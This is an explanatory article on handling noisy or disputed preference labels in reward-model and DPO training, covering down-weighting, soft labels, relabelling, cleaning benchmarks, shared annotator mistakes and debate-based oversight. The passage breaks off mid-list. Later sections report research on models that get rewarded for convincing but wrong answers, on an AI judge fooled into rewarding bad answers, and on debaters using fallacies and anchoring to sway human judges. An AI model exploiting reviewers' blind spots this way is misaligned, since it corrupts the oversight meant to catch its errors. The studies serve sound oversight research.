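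The developer should also report test results for each topic, since an average can hide opposite changes. If a cutoff raises accuracy on code from 80% to 84% and lowers it on ethics from 70% to 66%, the average stays at 75% when both topics have the same number of test pairs. In Muhumuza and colleagues' experiments, a standard classifier was 69% accurate overall, but 80% accurate on posts where the annotators agreed and 58% where they didn't. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the researchers scored the classifier against majority labels, which are less reliable on disputed posts.

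Small topics need extra test data, because with only fifty test pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of 11 points. That is too large to detect the changes in the example above.

### How finely to divide the data

A topic is useful for setting cutoffs if the disputed labels within it have similar error rates. In broad topics, they often don't. Disputes about code, for example, can involve matters of taste or plain errors. According to *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), preferences about code are partly subjective, but some of the reasons annotators gave relied on superficial features or ignored known facts about an algorithm's efficiency.

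Suppose 300 of the 500 disputed code labels are about whether the program works, and 84% of these are wrong. The other 200 are about style, and 24% are wrong. The developer should then keep the style labels, which raises the effective sample size from 6,470 to 6,506. The first split, between code and ethics, added about 480 effective labels compared with keeping everything, and this one adds only 36. Most of the benefit comes from separating the few topics that differ most.

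Dividing the data further can also do harm. Suppose there are 20 topics with 150 disputed labels each, and 25% of the disputed labels in every topic are wrong. The developer should keep them all. If auditors recheck ten labels per topic and the developer discards a topic's disputed labels whenever three or more of the ten are wrong, nine or ten topics will lose all their disputed labels by chance. The effective sample size falls by only about 3%, because 25% is close to break-even. Partial pooling would usually prevent these unnecessary discards, since the error rates found in the audits would vary between topics about as much as expected by chance, which makes *K* large.

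The developer should define the topics before looking at the rechecks, as with any other split. Topics can be defined by subject or by type of question, such as whether an answer is correct or whether it is tactful. If a language model sorts the prompts into topics, the developer should check its sorting too, because misfiled labels make the topics look more alike than they are.

### Modelling errors by group

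Some methods estimate separate error rates for different parts of the data and adjust the training accordingly, instead of discarding labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) does this for groups of people, such as men and women in a census dataset. The same mathematics would apply to topics.

Their estimates come from the classifier method described earlier, which counts confident predictions that contradict the label. They calculate the threshold for "confident" separately for each group. A classifier may be less confident about everything in one group, so with a shared threshold, few of that group's examples would count as confident, leaving little evidence about its bad labels.

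Wang and colleagues then apply the same kind of loss correction as CleanRM, using each group's error rates. They tested this by flipping labels at different rates in different groups and measuring *violation*, the largest gap between groups in the classifier's rates of true or false positives. On the census data (about 32,600 rows), the correction cut the violation from 8.4% to 1.4% with estimated error rates and to 1.5% with the true ones.

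On a credit dataset with 1,000 rows, the same correction raised the violation from 2.7% to about 11%. The researchers attribute this to the small size of the dataset. Estimation errors weren't the cause, since the true error rates gave an equally bad result. The researchers' settings suggest how a small dataset could have this effect. For men, they flipped 55% of the positive labels and 35% of the negative ones, so the correction divides by 1 − 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.1. Each positive label then counts 6.5 times as a positive and −5.5 times as a negative. These large weights average out over thousands of labels, but a handful of labels can dominate when there are only a few hundred. A second method, which needs less information about the error rates, did not have this problem.

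Correcting errors by group can also do harm when few labels are wrong. When Wang and colleagues applied the correction to the census data without flipping any labels, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and the violation rose from 0.5% to 3.5%. The original labels may contain some errors, but the result is a good reason to check that the share of bad labels differs between groups before correcting for it.

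### Modelling errors by pair

A developer can go further and estimate an error rate for every preference pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, introduced a version of DPO that does this, called FA-DPO. It treats each recorded label as the right one with probability 1 − ε and as a flipped one with probability ε:

probability of the recorded label = (1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*)

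where *p* is the language model's own probability that the recorded winner is better. A small logistic model predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the language model scores them. Training alternates between this small model and the language model.

The estimated ε determines how much a surprising label can change the language model. Suppose the model gives a recorded label a probability of 0.12. In ordinary DPO, the label has a weight of 0.88. Its weight falls to 0.43 with ε = 0.1 and to 0.12 with ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5 the label has no effect, and above that, training pushes the model towards the opposite label.

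Xu and colleagues flipped some of the labels in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and measured how accurately a small language model then picked the better response on a clean test set:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Best rival method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

The quality of the model's own responses improved less. With 40% of the labels flipped, FA-DPO's win rate against the model's starting version was 69.8%, compared with 67.3% for the best rival. With the original labels, it was 66.9%, practically the same as ordinary DPO's 67.0%. FA-DPO is therefore much better at handling planted errors than at improving on the original labels.

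The planted errors were also fairly easy to learn. The researchers used a logistic model to choose which labels to flip, and FA-DPO used another logistic model to find them. They restricted the second model to length features to make the test harder, but the flips depended strongly on length anyway. Zhang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that length is also a common source of reasonable disagreement in real data. If annotators differ in how much detail they like, FA-DPO could wrongly treat that difference as flipped labels, even with the topic added as another feature.

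*Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) makes the weaker assumption that the error rate never exceeds some limit. Suppose the limit is 30%. If the two responses were equally good, errors could raise A's share of the recorded labels to at most 65%. So A must be better if annotators choose it in more than 65% of similar pairs, and B must be better if they choose A in fewer than 35%. The method keeps these pairs, corrects any wrong labels, and sets aside the rest.

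The pairs in between are the contested ones, so a model trained only on the rest would have no examples of them. Cheng and colleagues prove that the model learns the right answers if its training data covers every kind of example, and they point out that their automatic selection breaks this condition. Their remedy is to have people relabel a random sample of the pairs the method set aside and give those pairs extra weight in training. If 1,000 pairs are contested and the budget covers 100 new labels, each relabeled pair would count about ten times. The new labels have to be right, which is easier for experts to ensure for code than for ethics.

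## When is it better to correct, down-weight or keep disputed labels?

A developer can limit the damage from a disputed label by discarding it, down-weighting it, turning it into a probability, reversing it, or replacing the response it describes. Down-weighting is usually better than discarding when the developer has only a rough idea of the error rate. Reversing labels helps only when about 70% or more of them are wrong. When people disagree because their tastes differ, there is a good case for keeping every vote.

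### Giving disputed labels less weight

Suppose the developer multiplies the contribution of label *i* by a weight *w*ᵢ. The label's average pull in the right direction is then proportional to *w*ᵢ(1 − 2*e*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is its chance of being wrong, and its scatter is *w*ᵢ instead of 1. The effective sample size becomes

*m* = (Σ*w*ᵢ(1 − 2*e*ᵢ))² / Σ*w*ᵢ²

At the best weights, the derivative of *m* with respect to each weight is zero. This gives *w*ᵢ = (*Q* / *S*) × (1 − 2*e*ᵢ), where *S* is the sum in the numerator and *Q* is the sum in the denominator. *Q* / *S* is the same for every label, so the best weights are proportional to 1 − 2*e*ᵢ, and *m* simplifies to Σ(1 − 2*e*ᵢ)².

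In the invented set of 10,000 labels, 4% of the 7,000 undisputed labels are wrong. If 30% of the 3,000 disputed labels are wrong, the best weights are 0.92 for an undisputed label and 0.40 for a disputed one, so the disputed label should count 43% as much. These weights give an effective sample size of 7,000 × 0.92² + 3,000 × 0.40² ≈ 6,405, compared with 5,837 for keeping everything at full weight and 5,925 for discarding every disputed label.

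The developer needs an error rate for each group of labels, but it can be some way off. This table shows what happens if the developer sets the weight at 43% and the true error rate turns out to be different:

| Share of disputed labels that are wrong | Keep all | Discard all disputed | Weight of 43% | Best possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,815 | 5,925 | 7,401 | 7,845 |
| 20% | 6,790 | 5,925 | 6,894 | 7,005 |
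| 30% | 5,837 | 5,925 | 6,405 | 6,405 |
| 40% | 4,956 | 5,925 | 5,934 | 6,045 |
| 50% | 4,147 | 5,925 | 5,481 | 5,925 |

A mistake of 10 percentage points reduces the effective sample size by less than 2%, and a mistake of 20 points reduces it by 6–7%. The 43% weight gives a larger effective sample than keeping or discarding all the disputed labels for any true rate between about 18% and 40%. It is also much safer than discarding a random half of them. For true rates between 10% and 50%, the 43% weight gives at most 444 fewer effective labels than the better of keeping and discarding, while discarding a random half can give 1,046 fewer.

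Weighting adds much less when the developer can rank the disputed labels well. If the two halves have error rates of 15% and 45%, as in the earlier split, discarding the worse half gives 6,600 effective labels, and the best weights give 6,675. Weighting also requires training on every label, so it doesn't suit a developer who can train on only 7,000. And if wrong labels do more harm in DPO than the formula predicts, as Cai and Li's simulation suggested, the weights on disputed labels should be lower than 1 − 2*e*ᵢ implies.

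When more than half of a group's labels are wrong, 1 − 2*e* is negative, which means that the developer should use those labels in reverse. But reversing a whole group at full weight also makes its correct labels wrong. If 60% are wrong, as for the disputed code labels in the earlier example, 40% will be wrong after the reversal. With a break-even rate of 29%, that is still too many, and the developer would do better to discard the group. Reversing beats discarding only if more than 71% are wrong. Between 29% and 71%, a developer who can't use partial weights should discard the labels.

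### Soft labels

Ordinary training treats the recorded label as certain. A *soft label* replaces it with a probability *q* that the recorded winner really is better. If *p* is the reward model's own probability for that response, the loss becomes

loss = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

Training then widens the score gap when *p* is below *q* and narrows it when *p* is above *q*.

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe one way to choose *q*. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred one's and averaged the differences over the ten models. They call this average the *preference strength* and set *q* = σ(strength), with the same σ as in the reward model's loss.

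Three pairs from HH-RLHF show how this works. In the first, a user asks how to study efficiently, and "That's a tough one" is labelled better than a paragraph of sensible advice. The label's strength is −5.86, so *q* is 0.3% and training in effect reverses the label. In the second, a user wants a running routine and both responses ask what kind. The strength is close to zero and *q* is 50%. In the third, refusing to give out a singer's home address is labelled better. The strength is 9.16 and *q* is more than 99.9%.

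To test the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the validation pairs, sorted the pairs by strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the labels in the lowest group, 54% in the group closest to zero and 96% in the highest. If GPT-4 was right, 84% of the labels in the lowest group were wrong, enough to justify reversing them, while the labels near zero were correct only slightly more often than chance.

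They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The highest tenth wasn't the best to train on, because the model overfitted to it. A developer who kept only the most clear-cut labels would therefore lose useful ones.

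This method doesn't require a noise rate, but it assumes that σ(strength) is close to the true probability that a label is right. The ten reward models were trained on the same labels they scored, so bad labels that follow a pattern, such as those favouring dead links, may get a high *q*. About 25% of the training labels had negative strength, close to the earlier estimates for HH-RLHF.

With several annotators per pair, the developer can set *q* from the votes. If three of four annotators prefer response A, *q* is 75%, and the best-fitting score gap is log 3, or about 1.1 points. Keeping all four votes as separate labels has the same effect as training on this soft label, because the four losses add up to four times the soft-label loss.

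The argument for keeping disputed labels is strong when the disagreement is a matter of taste. In the earlier example, a filter cut a 20% minority's share of the labels to 9%. Training on vote shares would keep it at 20% on average, and the developer wouldn't need to estimate a noise rate.

Annotators' slips make vote shares less accurate. If everyone prefers A but 10% of votes are slips, the model learns to be 90% sure instead of nearly certain. It still picks the right response, so the harm is modest. But if most annotators miss a flaw in a proof, the vote share favours the wrong response, and softening the label doesn't help.

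A vote share of 50% is also ambiguous, because annotators may all find the two responses equally good or may split into two camps with strong and opposite views. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't distinguish these cases, but the models in *Diverging Preferences* that predict the spread of opinion can.

A soft label of 50% and a weight of zero both express complete doubt about a label, but they affect training differently. The soft label trains the model to treat the two responses as equally good, which is right for the two running replies but wrong if a careless annotator labeled a clear case at random. With a weight of zero, the model can learn from other pairs which response is better.

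### Correcting the loss for an assumed flip rate

Like CleanRM, a developer can keep every label and correct the training loss for the expected errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for DPO with a single assumed flip rate ε for all labels:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) − ε × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 25% of the labels are wrong, the developer sets ε to 25%, and the model gives the better response a probability of 0.88. Correct labels then widen the gap with a weight of 0.62, and wrong labels narrow it with a weight of 1.38. On average the gap widens by 0.75 × 0.62 − 0.25 × 1.38 = 0.12, the same as with perfect labels. Under ordinary DPO, the average is 0.75 × 0.12 − 0.25 × 0.88 = −0.13, so the gap would shrink until the probability fell to 0.75.

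If the developer assumes 10% when the true rate is 25%, the correction is incomplete and the model settles at 81%. Assuming 40% is worse. When the model's predicted probability is 0.88, the average push is then 0.87 instead of 0.12, about seven times too strong, and the model quickly becomes overconfident. A developer who is unsure of the rate should therefore assume a low one.

Correcting every label with a single assumed error rate ε can't distinguish good labels from bad ones, even if ε is right. When the model's predictions are close to 50% on most pairs, the correction multiplies every label's influence by the same number, so the effective sample size is no higher than if all the labels were kept uncorrected. The correction can fix the model's confidence, but it adds information only if the assumed rates differ between groups or pairs.

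In *Clean First, Align Later*, the benchmark of cleaning methods, robust DPO produced a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four datasets when trained on uncleaned data, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. A poorly chosen flip rate could explain the result, but the benchmark's list of training settings doesn't include one.

### Reversing labels with help from people

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the most successful use of reversed labels. Its researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and cleaned them in two stages.

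In the first stage, annotators used search engines and language models to check pairs, producing what the researchers call *gold* labels. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar gold examples in their instructions, and the researchers trained a reward model on these pairs. They looked for gold pairs that the reward model got wrong and collected more pairs like them. This stage covered about a million pairs over eight rounds.

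The second stage had no human labelling. The researchers trained another reward model on the gold labels alone, then kept labels that agreed with this gold model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges. This left 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. They also tried reversing labels from the discarded pool.

To check these decisions, people judged random samples of the kept and reversed pairs:

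| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with the kept labels | People agreed with the reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

If people's judgements were right, 8% of the labels that the final filter reversed were wrong afterwards, so reversing them was clearly better than discarding them. If the two earlier models had been the filter, 40% would have been wrong, and discarding would have been better.

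The reward models' test scores fit this explanation. In an early version of the project, the average score after eight rounds was 72.2 with the original labels, 79.0 with filtering alone, and 83.0 with filtering and reversed labels. Without the human guidance, the score was 74.2 with filtering alone and 74.5 with filtering and reversed labels. In most of the earlier rounds without guidance, reversing labels slightly lowered the score.

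Better human checking also produced larger gains. Checks by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the starting model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools. A developer who plans to reverse labels should probably pay for careful checks of a few pairs before quick checks of many.

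### Choosing between two annotators

When annotators disagree, the developer can also try to keep whichever label is right. In *Collaborative Refining for Learning from Inaccurate Labels*, Han, Sun and colleagues train a separate model on each annotator's labels. For each disputed example, they keep the label with the lowest loss under its own annotator's model.

Suppose A is the right answer, one annotator errs 10% of the time and the other 30%. Ideal models of the two annotators would assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 to A. If the better annotator chooses B and the other chooses A, the loss is −log 0.1 = 2.3 for B and −log 0.7 = 0.36 for A, so the method keeps A even though it comes from the less reliable annotator.

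The developer doesn't need to know the error rates, only that each annotator is right more than half the time, whichever answer is correct. Han and colleagues also assume that errors don't depend on the example's content, which fits preference data poorly. On close pairs, both models' predictions would be near 50% and the losses would hardly differ, so the choice would be nearly arbitrary.

Their method keeps one label for every disputed example but discards the 20% of undisputed examples that fit the models worst.

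### Replacing the response

Reversing a label doesn't help if both responses are bad. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use comparisons to improve the responses themselves. Their method works on demonstrations, which are example answers that a language model learns to imitate before any training on preferences. Each round has four steps:

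1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it didn't see, so that it can't repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask an annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the annotator prefers the new one, up to a cap of 15% of the dataset per round, and train a fresh model on the result.

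In one case, a person asked to explain a random forest described an unmapped area of woodland. An annotator replaced that answer with a model's explanation of the machine-learning method.

Ye and colleagues simulated unreliable supervision by having small language models write the demonstrations and make the comparisons for larger ones. They tested this on maths, database code and safe instruction-following. Refinement improved the models in all four set-ups, while DPO with equally unreliable comparisons gave little or no improvement. DPO worked when the comparisons were perfect. The researchers argue that DPO needs a strong penalty for changing the model when comparisons are unreliable, and that this penalty prevents it from correcting what the model learned from bad demonstrations.

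A similar pattern appeared with people working under time pressure, who had one or two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two answers. This test used 1,000 instructions and ran for only two rounds.

The method doesn't need a noise rate. Ye and colleagues write that the data will improve as long as the annotator picks the better response more than half the time, but this also depends on how good the new answers are. Suppose the new answers would fix a mistake in 200 cases and introduce one in 100. An annotator who is right 60% of the time accepts 120 of the fixes and 40 of the new mistakes, for a net gain of 80. If the new answers would instead fix 100 mistakes and introduce 200, the same annotator accepts 60 fixes and 80 new mistakes, and the data gets worse. The models in these experiments were generally better than their training data. That advantage will shrink as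 the data improves, which may be one reason participants chose fewer new answers in the second round.

Comparisons were still necessary. When the researchers replaced the same share of demonstrations without asking anyone, performance fell.

### Leaving part of the data unfitted

SelectiveRM, a method from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, lets the reward model ignore some labels during training. Like CleanRM, it works on labels for single responses and matches two collections at the lowest total cost, a technique called *optimal transport*. Here the collections are the recorded labels and the reward model's current predictions. The cost of matching label *i* to the prediction for response *j* is

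cost = (distance between the texts of *i* and *j*)² + loss of the prediction for *j* against label *i*

A match therefore has a small penalty if the texts are similar and the prediction fits the label. The method has to match only a share κ of the labels, and the rest have no effect on that training step. Suppose the model rates ten nearly identical helpful replies as good, but only nine are labeled "good" and one is labeled "bad". If κ is 100%, the model has to fit the "bad" label too, but if κ is 90%, the solution with the smallest total penalty leaves it out.

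The developer sets κ, and Pan and colleagues found that the best value was roughly 1 minus the noise rate. Setting κ well therefore depends on knowing the noise rate, much as setting a discard fraction does, although a label that SelectiveRM leaves out in one step can return in a later one. The developer may not know the rate, and estimates for HH-RLHF differ. Pan and colleagues used confident learning to estimate that 39% of its labels were wrong, which would suggest a κ of 0.61. The other estimates of about 25% would suggest 0.75.

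In the main tests of SelectiveRM, researchers flipped some of the training labels and measured *R*² on clean test labels. On HelpSteer, ordinary training reached 0.087, a simple loss correction 0.116, the best rival method 0.275 and SelectiveRM 0.308. Most of SelectiveRM's gain over ordinary training came from leaving labels out, since leaving them out without comparing the texts reached 0.279. On UltraFeedback, SelectiveRM was barely ahead of the best rival, at 0.461 against 0.456.

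SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels are more consistent across similar texts than wrong ones. This usually holds when the errors are planted, but it fails when annotators all make the same mistake on the same kind of text. SelectiveRM would fit those wrong labels.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

The benchmark in *Clean First, Align Later* tests 13 ways to clean preference data. Ten of them combine five ways to flag doubtful labels with two treatments, removing the pair or reversing its label:

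- GPT-4o scores both responses, and the label is doubtful if the recorded loser scores higher.
- Eight reward models trained on the dataset score both responses, and the labels that fit worst are doubtful.
- Six public reward models vote, and the label is doubtful if all six contradict it.
- The same six vote, and a majority is enough.
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps it to predict each response, and the labels with the lowest difference between winner and loser are doubtful.

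The other three methods select data by the quality of the prompt or the preferred response and don't check the label.

The researchers applied each method to four datasets, ranging from about 8,700 training pairs in HelpSteer2 to 160,800 in HH-RLHF. They trained Llama 3 8B on the results with DPO, and a separate reward model scored its answers. Each cell below gives the average reward after removing the doubtful pairs, then after reversing their labels:

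| How labels were flagged | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Eight trained reward models | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six public models | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Majority of the six | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
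| Help from the prompt | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removing pairs gave a higher reward than reversing labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, while reversal did so in only 3, once by 0.005. The 71% threshold predicts this result if about half the flagged labels were wrong, as Yeh and colleagues found when they checked labels that a whole committee contradicted.

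The researchers offer another explanation, based on reading 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is likely to be good, so reversing the label can't fix the pair.

Removing the pairs that a majority of the six models contradicted gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. As in Yeh and colleagues' experiment, part of this success may come from the voting models and the scoring model favoring similar answers. When GPT-4o compared each cleaned model's answers with the uncleaned model's on 200 prompts, majority removal was best only on HelpSteer2. This comparison counts ties as successes, so even a model identical to the uncleaned one would score above 50%, and with 200 prompts the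 margin of error is about 6 or 7 points.

Some of the results are hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models contradicted cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every pair that a majority of the models contradicted, which included those pairs and many more, raised it to 8.48. The table has no margins of error, so we can't rule out large differences between training runs.

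It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from removing bad labels. One of the methods that don't check labels keeps only the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, which is less than 4% of HH-RLHF. It raised the average reward on that dataset from 6.00 to 6.72. The benchmark has no comparison with random removal, so shorter training may explain part of the gain.

For two of the methods, the researchers tested removing between 10% and 40% of pairs and concluded that removing 20% to 30% works best. Their average rewards support this only weakly. Of the eight combinations of method and dataset, four had the highest average reward at 10%, one at 20%, two at 30% and one at 40%.

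The researchers then tested majority removal and the topic-tag method with eight training algorithms and five base models. With Llama 3 8B, majority removal raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and the topic-tag method raised it in 25. Majority removal still improved results on all four datasets when the algorithm was robust DPO, which already corrects the loss for bad labels.

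Results varied more between base models. With DPO, majority removal raised the reward in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the topic-tag method did so in 10. Majority removal raised the reward for every base model on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but lowered it for three of the five on HelpSteer2. The researchers tested the other 11 methods only with Llama 3 8B and DPO, so the ranking of those methods may not hold for other models or algorithms.

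## What if annotators agree and are all wrong?

Most of these treatments start from a sign that a label may be wrong, usually a disagreement between judges. If every judge makes the same mistake, that sign is missing. A dispute filter keeps those labels and can make them a larger share of the training data. The developer can bring in better judges, or accept only conclusions that would still hold if a certain number of labels were wrong without anyone noticing. Either way, the developer has to make assumptions about shared mistakes, and agreement between annotators can't confirm those assumptions.

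### What the filter leaves behind

In the invented set of 10,000 labels, 280 of the 7,000 undisputed labels are wrong. Suppose 250 of the 10,000 pairs have the flaw that Bai and colleagues noticed, where one response contains an impressive but broken web link. Annotators who click the link prefer the other response, but only 20% click. One annotator supplies the label and a second checks it.

Both annotators miss the dead link in 64% of these pairs and both catch it in 4%. They disagree in the other 32%, where half of the recorded labels are right.

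| | Before filtering | After discarding all disputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Wrong labels | 1,180 (11.8%) | 280 (4.0%) |
| Labels on dead-link pairs | 250 | 170 |
| Wrong labels on dead-link pairs | 200 (80%) | 160 (94%) |

The filter removes 40 of the 50 correct labels on the dead-link pairs, because a correct label there usually comes from the one annotator who clicked the link. Dead links cause 17% of the wrong labels before filtering and 57% after, even though the filter looks successful overall.

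If two annotators err independently at rate *e* on some kind of pair, the error rate among the labels they agree on is

*e*² / (*e*² + (1 − *e*)²)

Keeping only the pairs on which two annotators agree lowers an error rate of 20% to 6%, but raises one of 80% to 94%. The filter therefore helps on pairs that annotators usually get right and hurts on pairs that they usually get wrong. Requiring three annotators to agree strengthens both effects, raising the 80% error rate to 98%.

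### Random and systematic errors

The errors on dead-link pairs are systematic and all favour the same kind of response. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that errors can bias an analysis even when accuracy and agreement between annotators are high.

Collecting more labels can make up for random errors but not systematic ones. A reward model trained on 250 dead-link pairs may learn that such links are good, and one trained on 25,000 will learn it more thoroughly. According to *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), human label errors correlate with the text, so models can learn them, and robustness to artificial noise doesn't carry over to them.

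*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates how label errors affect Laya, a model that chooses between options for a given message. Randomly changing 3.5% of the training labels would lower Laya's accuracy by about 0.1 points, while swapping the same share between easily confused options would lower it by about 1.3 points. Both figures are interpolated between training runs at other noise levels, so the ratio between them is only approximate.

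Real disagreements in that data looked more like the harmful kind. An independent language model gave a different answer from the reference label on 37 of 1,065 test items. Of these disagreements, 33 were on questions with several options, and in 18 of those the model chose the easily confused option, about twice as often as expected by chance.

The paper also uses these disagreements to estimate how many of Laya's apparent errors might be due to bad test labels. On average, only 15 of Laya's 140 errors were on items where the two labellings differed. The paper attributes the other 89% to the model. That is probably right for most of them, but if both labellings contain the same mistake, a correct answer from Laya is counted as an error, and a second labeller can't reveal it.

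### How reviewers come to share a mistake

In the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the *Cognitive Science* page lists several causes of systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Annotators who look at the same persuasive answer can share any of these.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested what happens when people check an AI system's answer. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

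GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After doing their own research, participants were right on 74%, or 73% if they also had GPT-4's suggestions for what to research, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Their research made some difference, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. But even when it was wrong, they were more confident in it after the research than before. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it, and one wrote that this left only the conclusion "that AI was correct".

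If two annotators both accepted GPT-4's answer every time, they would agree on all 48 questions and be wrong on 12. The noise rate would be 25%, but the dispute rate would be zero, so a dispute filter would discard none of the bad labels. This is the extreme case, because real participants didn't defer completely. Recchia and colleagues didn't report how often participants agreed with one another.

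The participants weren't experts, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Specialists would presumably catch more of its mistakes, though a newer model's mistakes may be harder to catch. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker with experts or with better checking procedures. Developers can take the simple precaution of having annotators record their own judgement before they see a model's.

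### Training concentrates the mistakes that people miss

Shared mistakes may become more common as training goes on. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper on plans to have AI systems carry out safety research, argues that training on human approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain an error that reviewers notice and 2% contain one they don't. Training reduces the first kind to 1% but leaves the second at 2%, because reviewers mark down only the errors they notice. The total error rate falls from 12% to 3%, but reviewers now miss two thirds of the errors instead of a sixth. If the errors they miss make answers look better, as dead links do, training will also make those errors more common.

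Annotators who then label the new model's answers will have fewer obvious errors to disagree about. The dispute rate may fall while the share of bad labels that are undisputed rises. A developer would be wrong to take the lower dispute rate as a sign of better labels and relax the checks.

Bowkis and colleagues argue this point but do not measure it. They cite convincing but false mathematical proofs by current models, and they acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Related evidence comes from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the judge gets fooled into giving high rewards to bad answers, and that adding an opponent who argues against the answer reduced the problem.

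### More judges, and debates between models

Adding more judges helps only if they don't share the mistake. If seven independent judges each have a 20% chance of getting a question wrong, their majority vote is wrong about 3% of the time. If a shared bias raises each judge's chance of error to 60%, the majority is wrong about 71% of the time. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) makes the same point about juries, which can amplify an error that the jurors share.

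Model judges often share errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

Judges who confer can end up agreeing on a wrong answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) set up panels of seven copies of one language model and prompted some copies to start with a false belief. During discussion, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so a varied panel is a better check than a large uniform one.

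The panels in that study had first read a *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so a judge can correctly answer questions that would otherwise be too difficult. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% when they judged alone, and from 43.1% to 62.5% when groups voted. About half of the participants had started with a mistaken belief about the topic, and more than a third of the group verdicts were still wrong after the debate.

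Debaters can also exploit weaknesses that judges share. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to include fallacies, jargon, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. They did this for both true and false accusations, and it moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one language model, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

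### Letting a debater overrule the humans

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), AISI treats systematic error as the main worry about human judges and expects random errors to average out over training. Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a way to make debate safer when some human answers are systematically wrong and nobody knows which.

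The proposal starts from an assumption about how common the errors are. Let μ be a distribution of questions, which specifies how often each question comes up. Irving assumes that

probability that the human answer to a question drawn from μ is wrong ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as 1%. The errors can be anywhere, and they can all point in the same direction. The debate then has an extra rule:

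1. Alice, one of the AI systems, argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. The argument rests on human answers to smaller questions.
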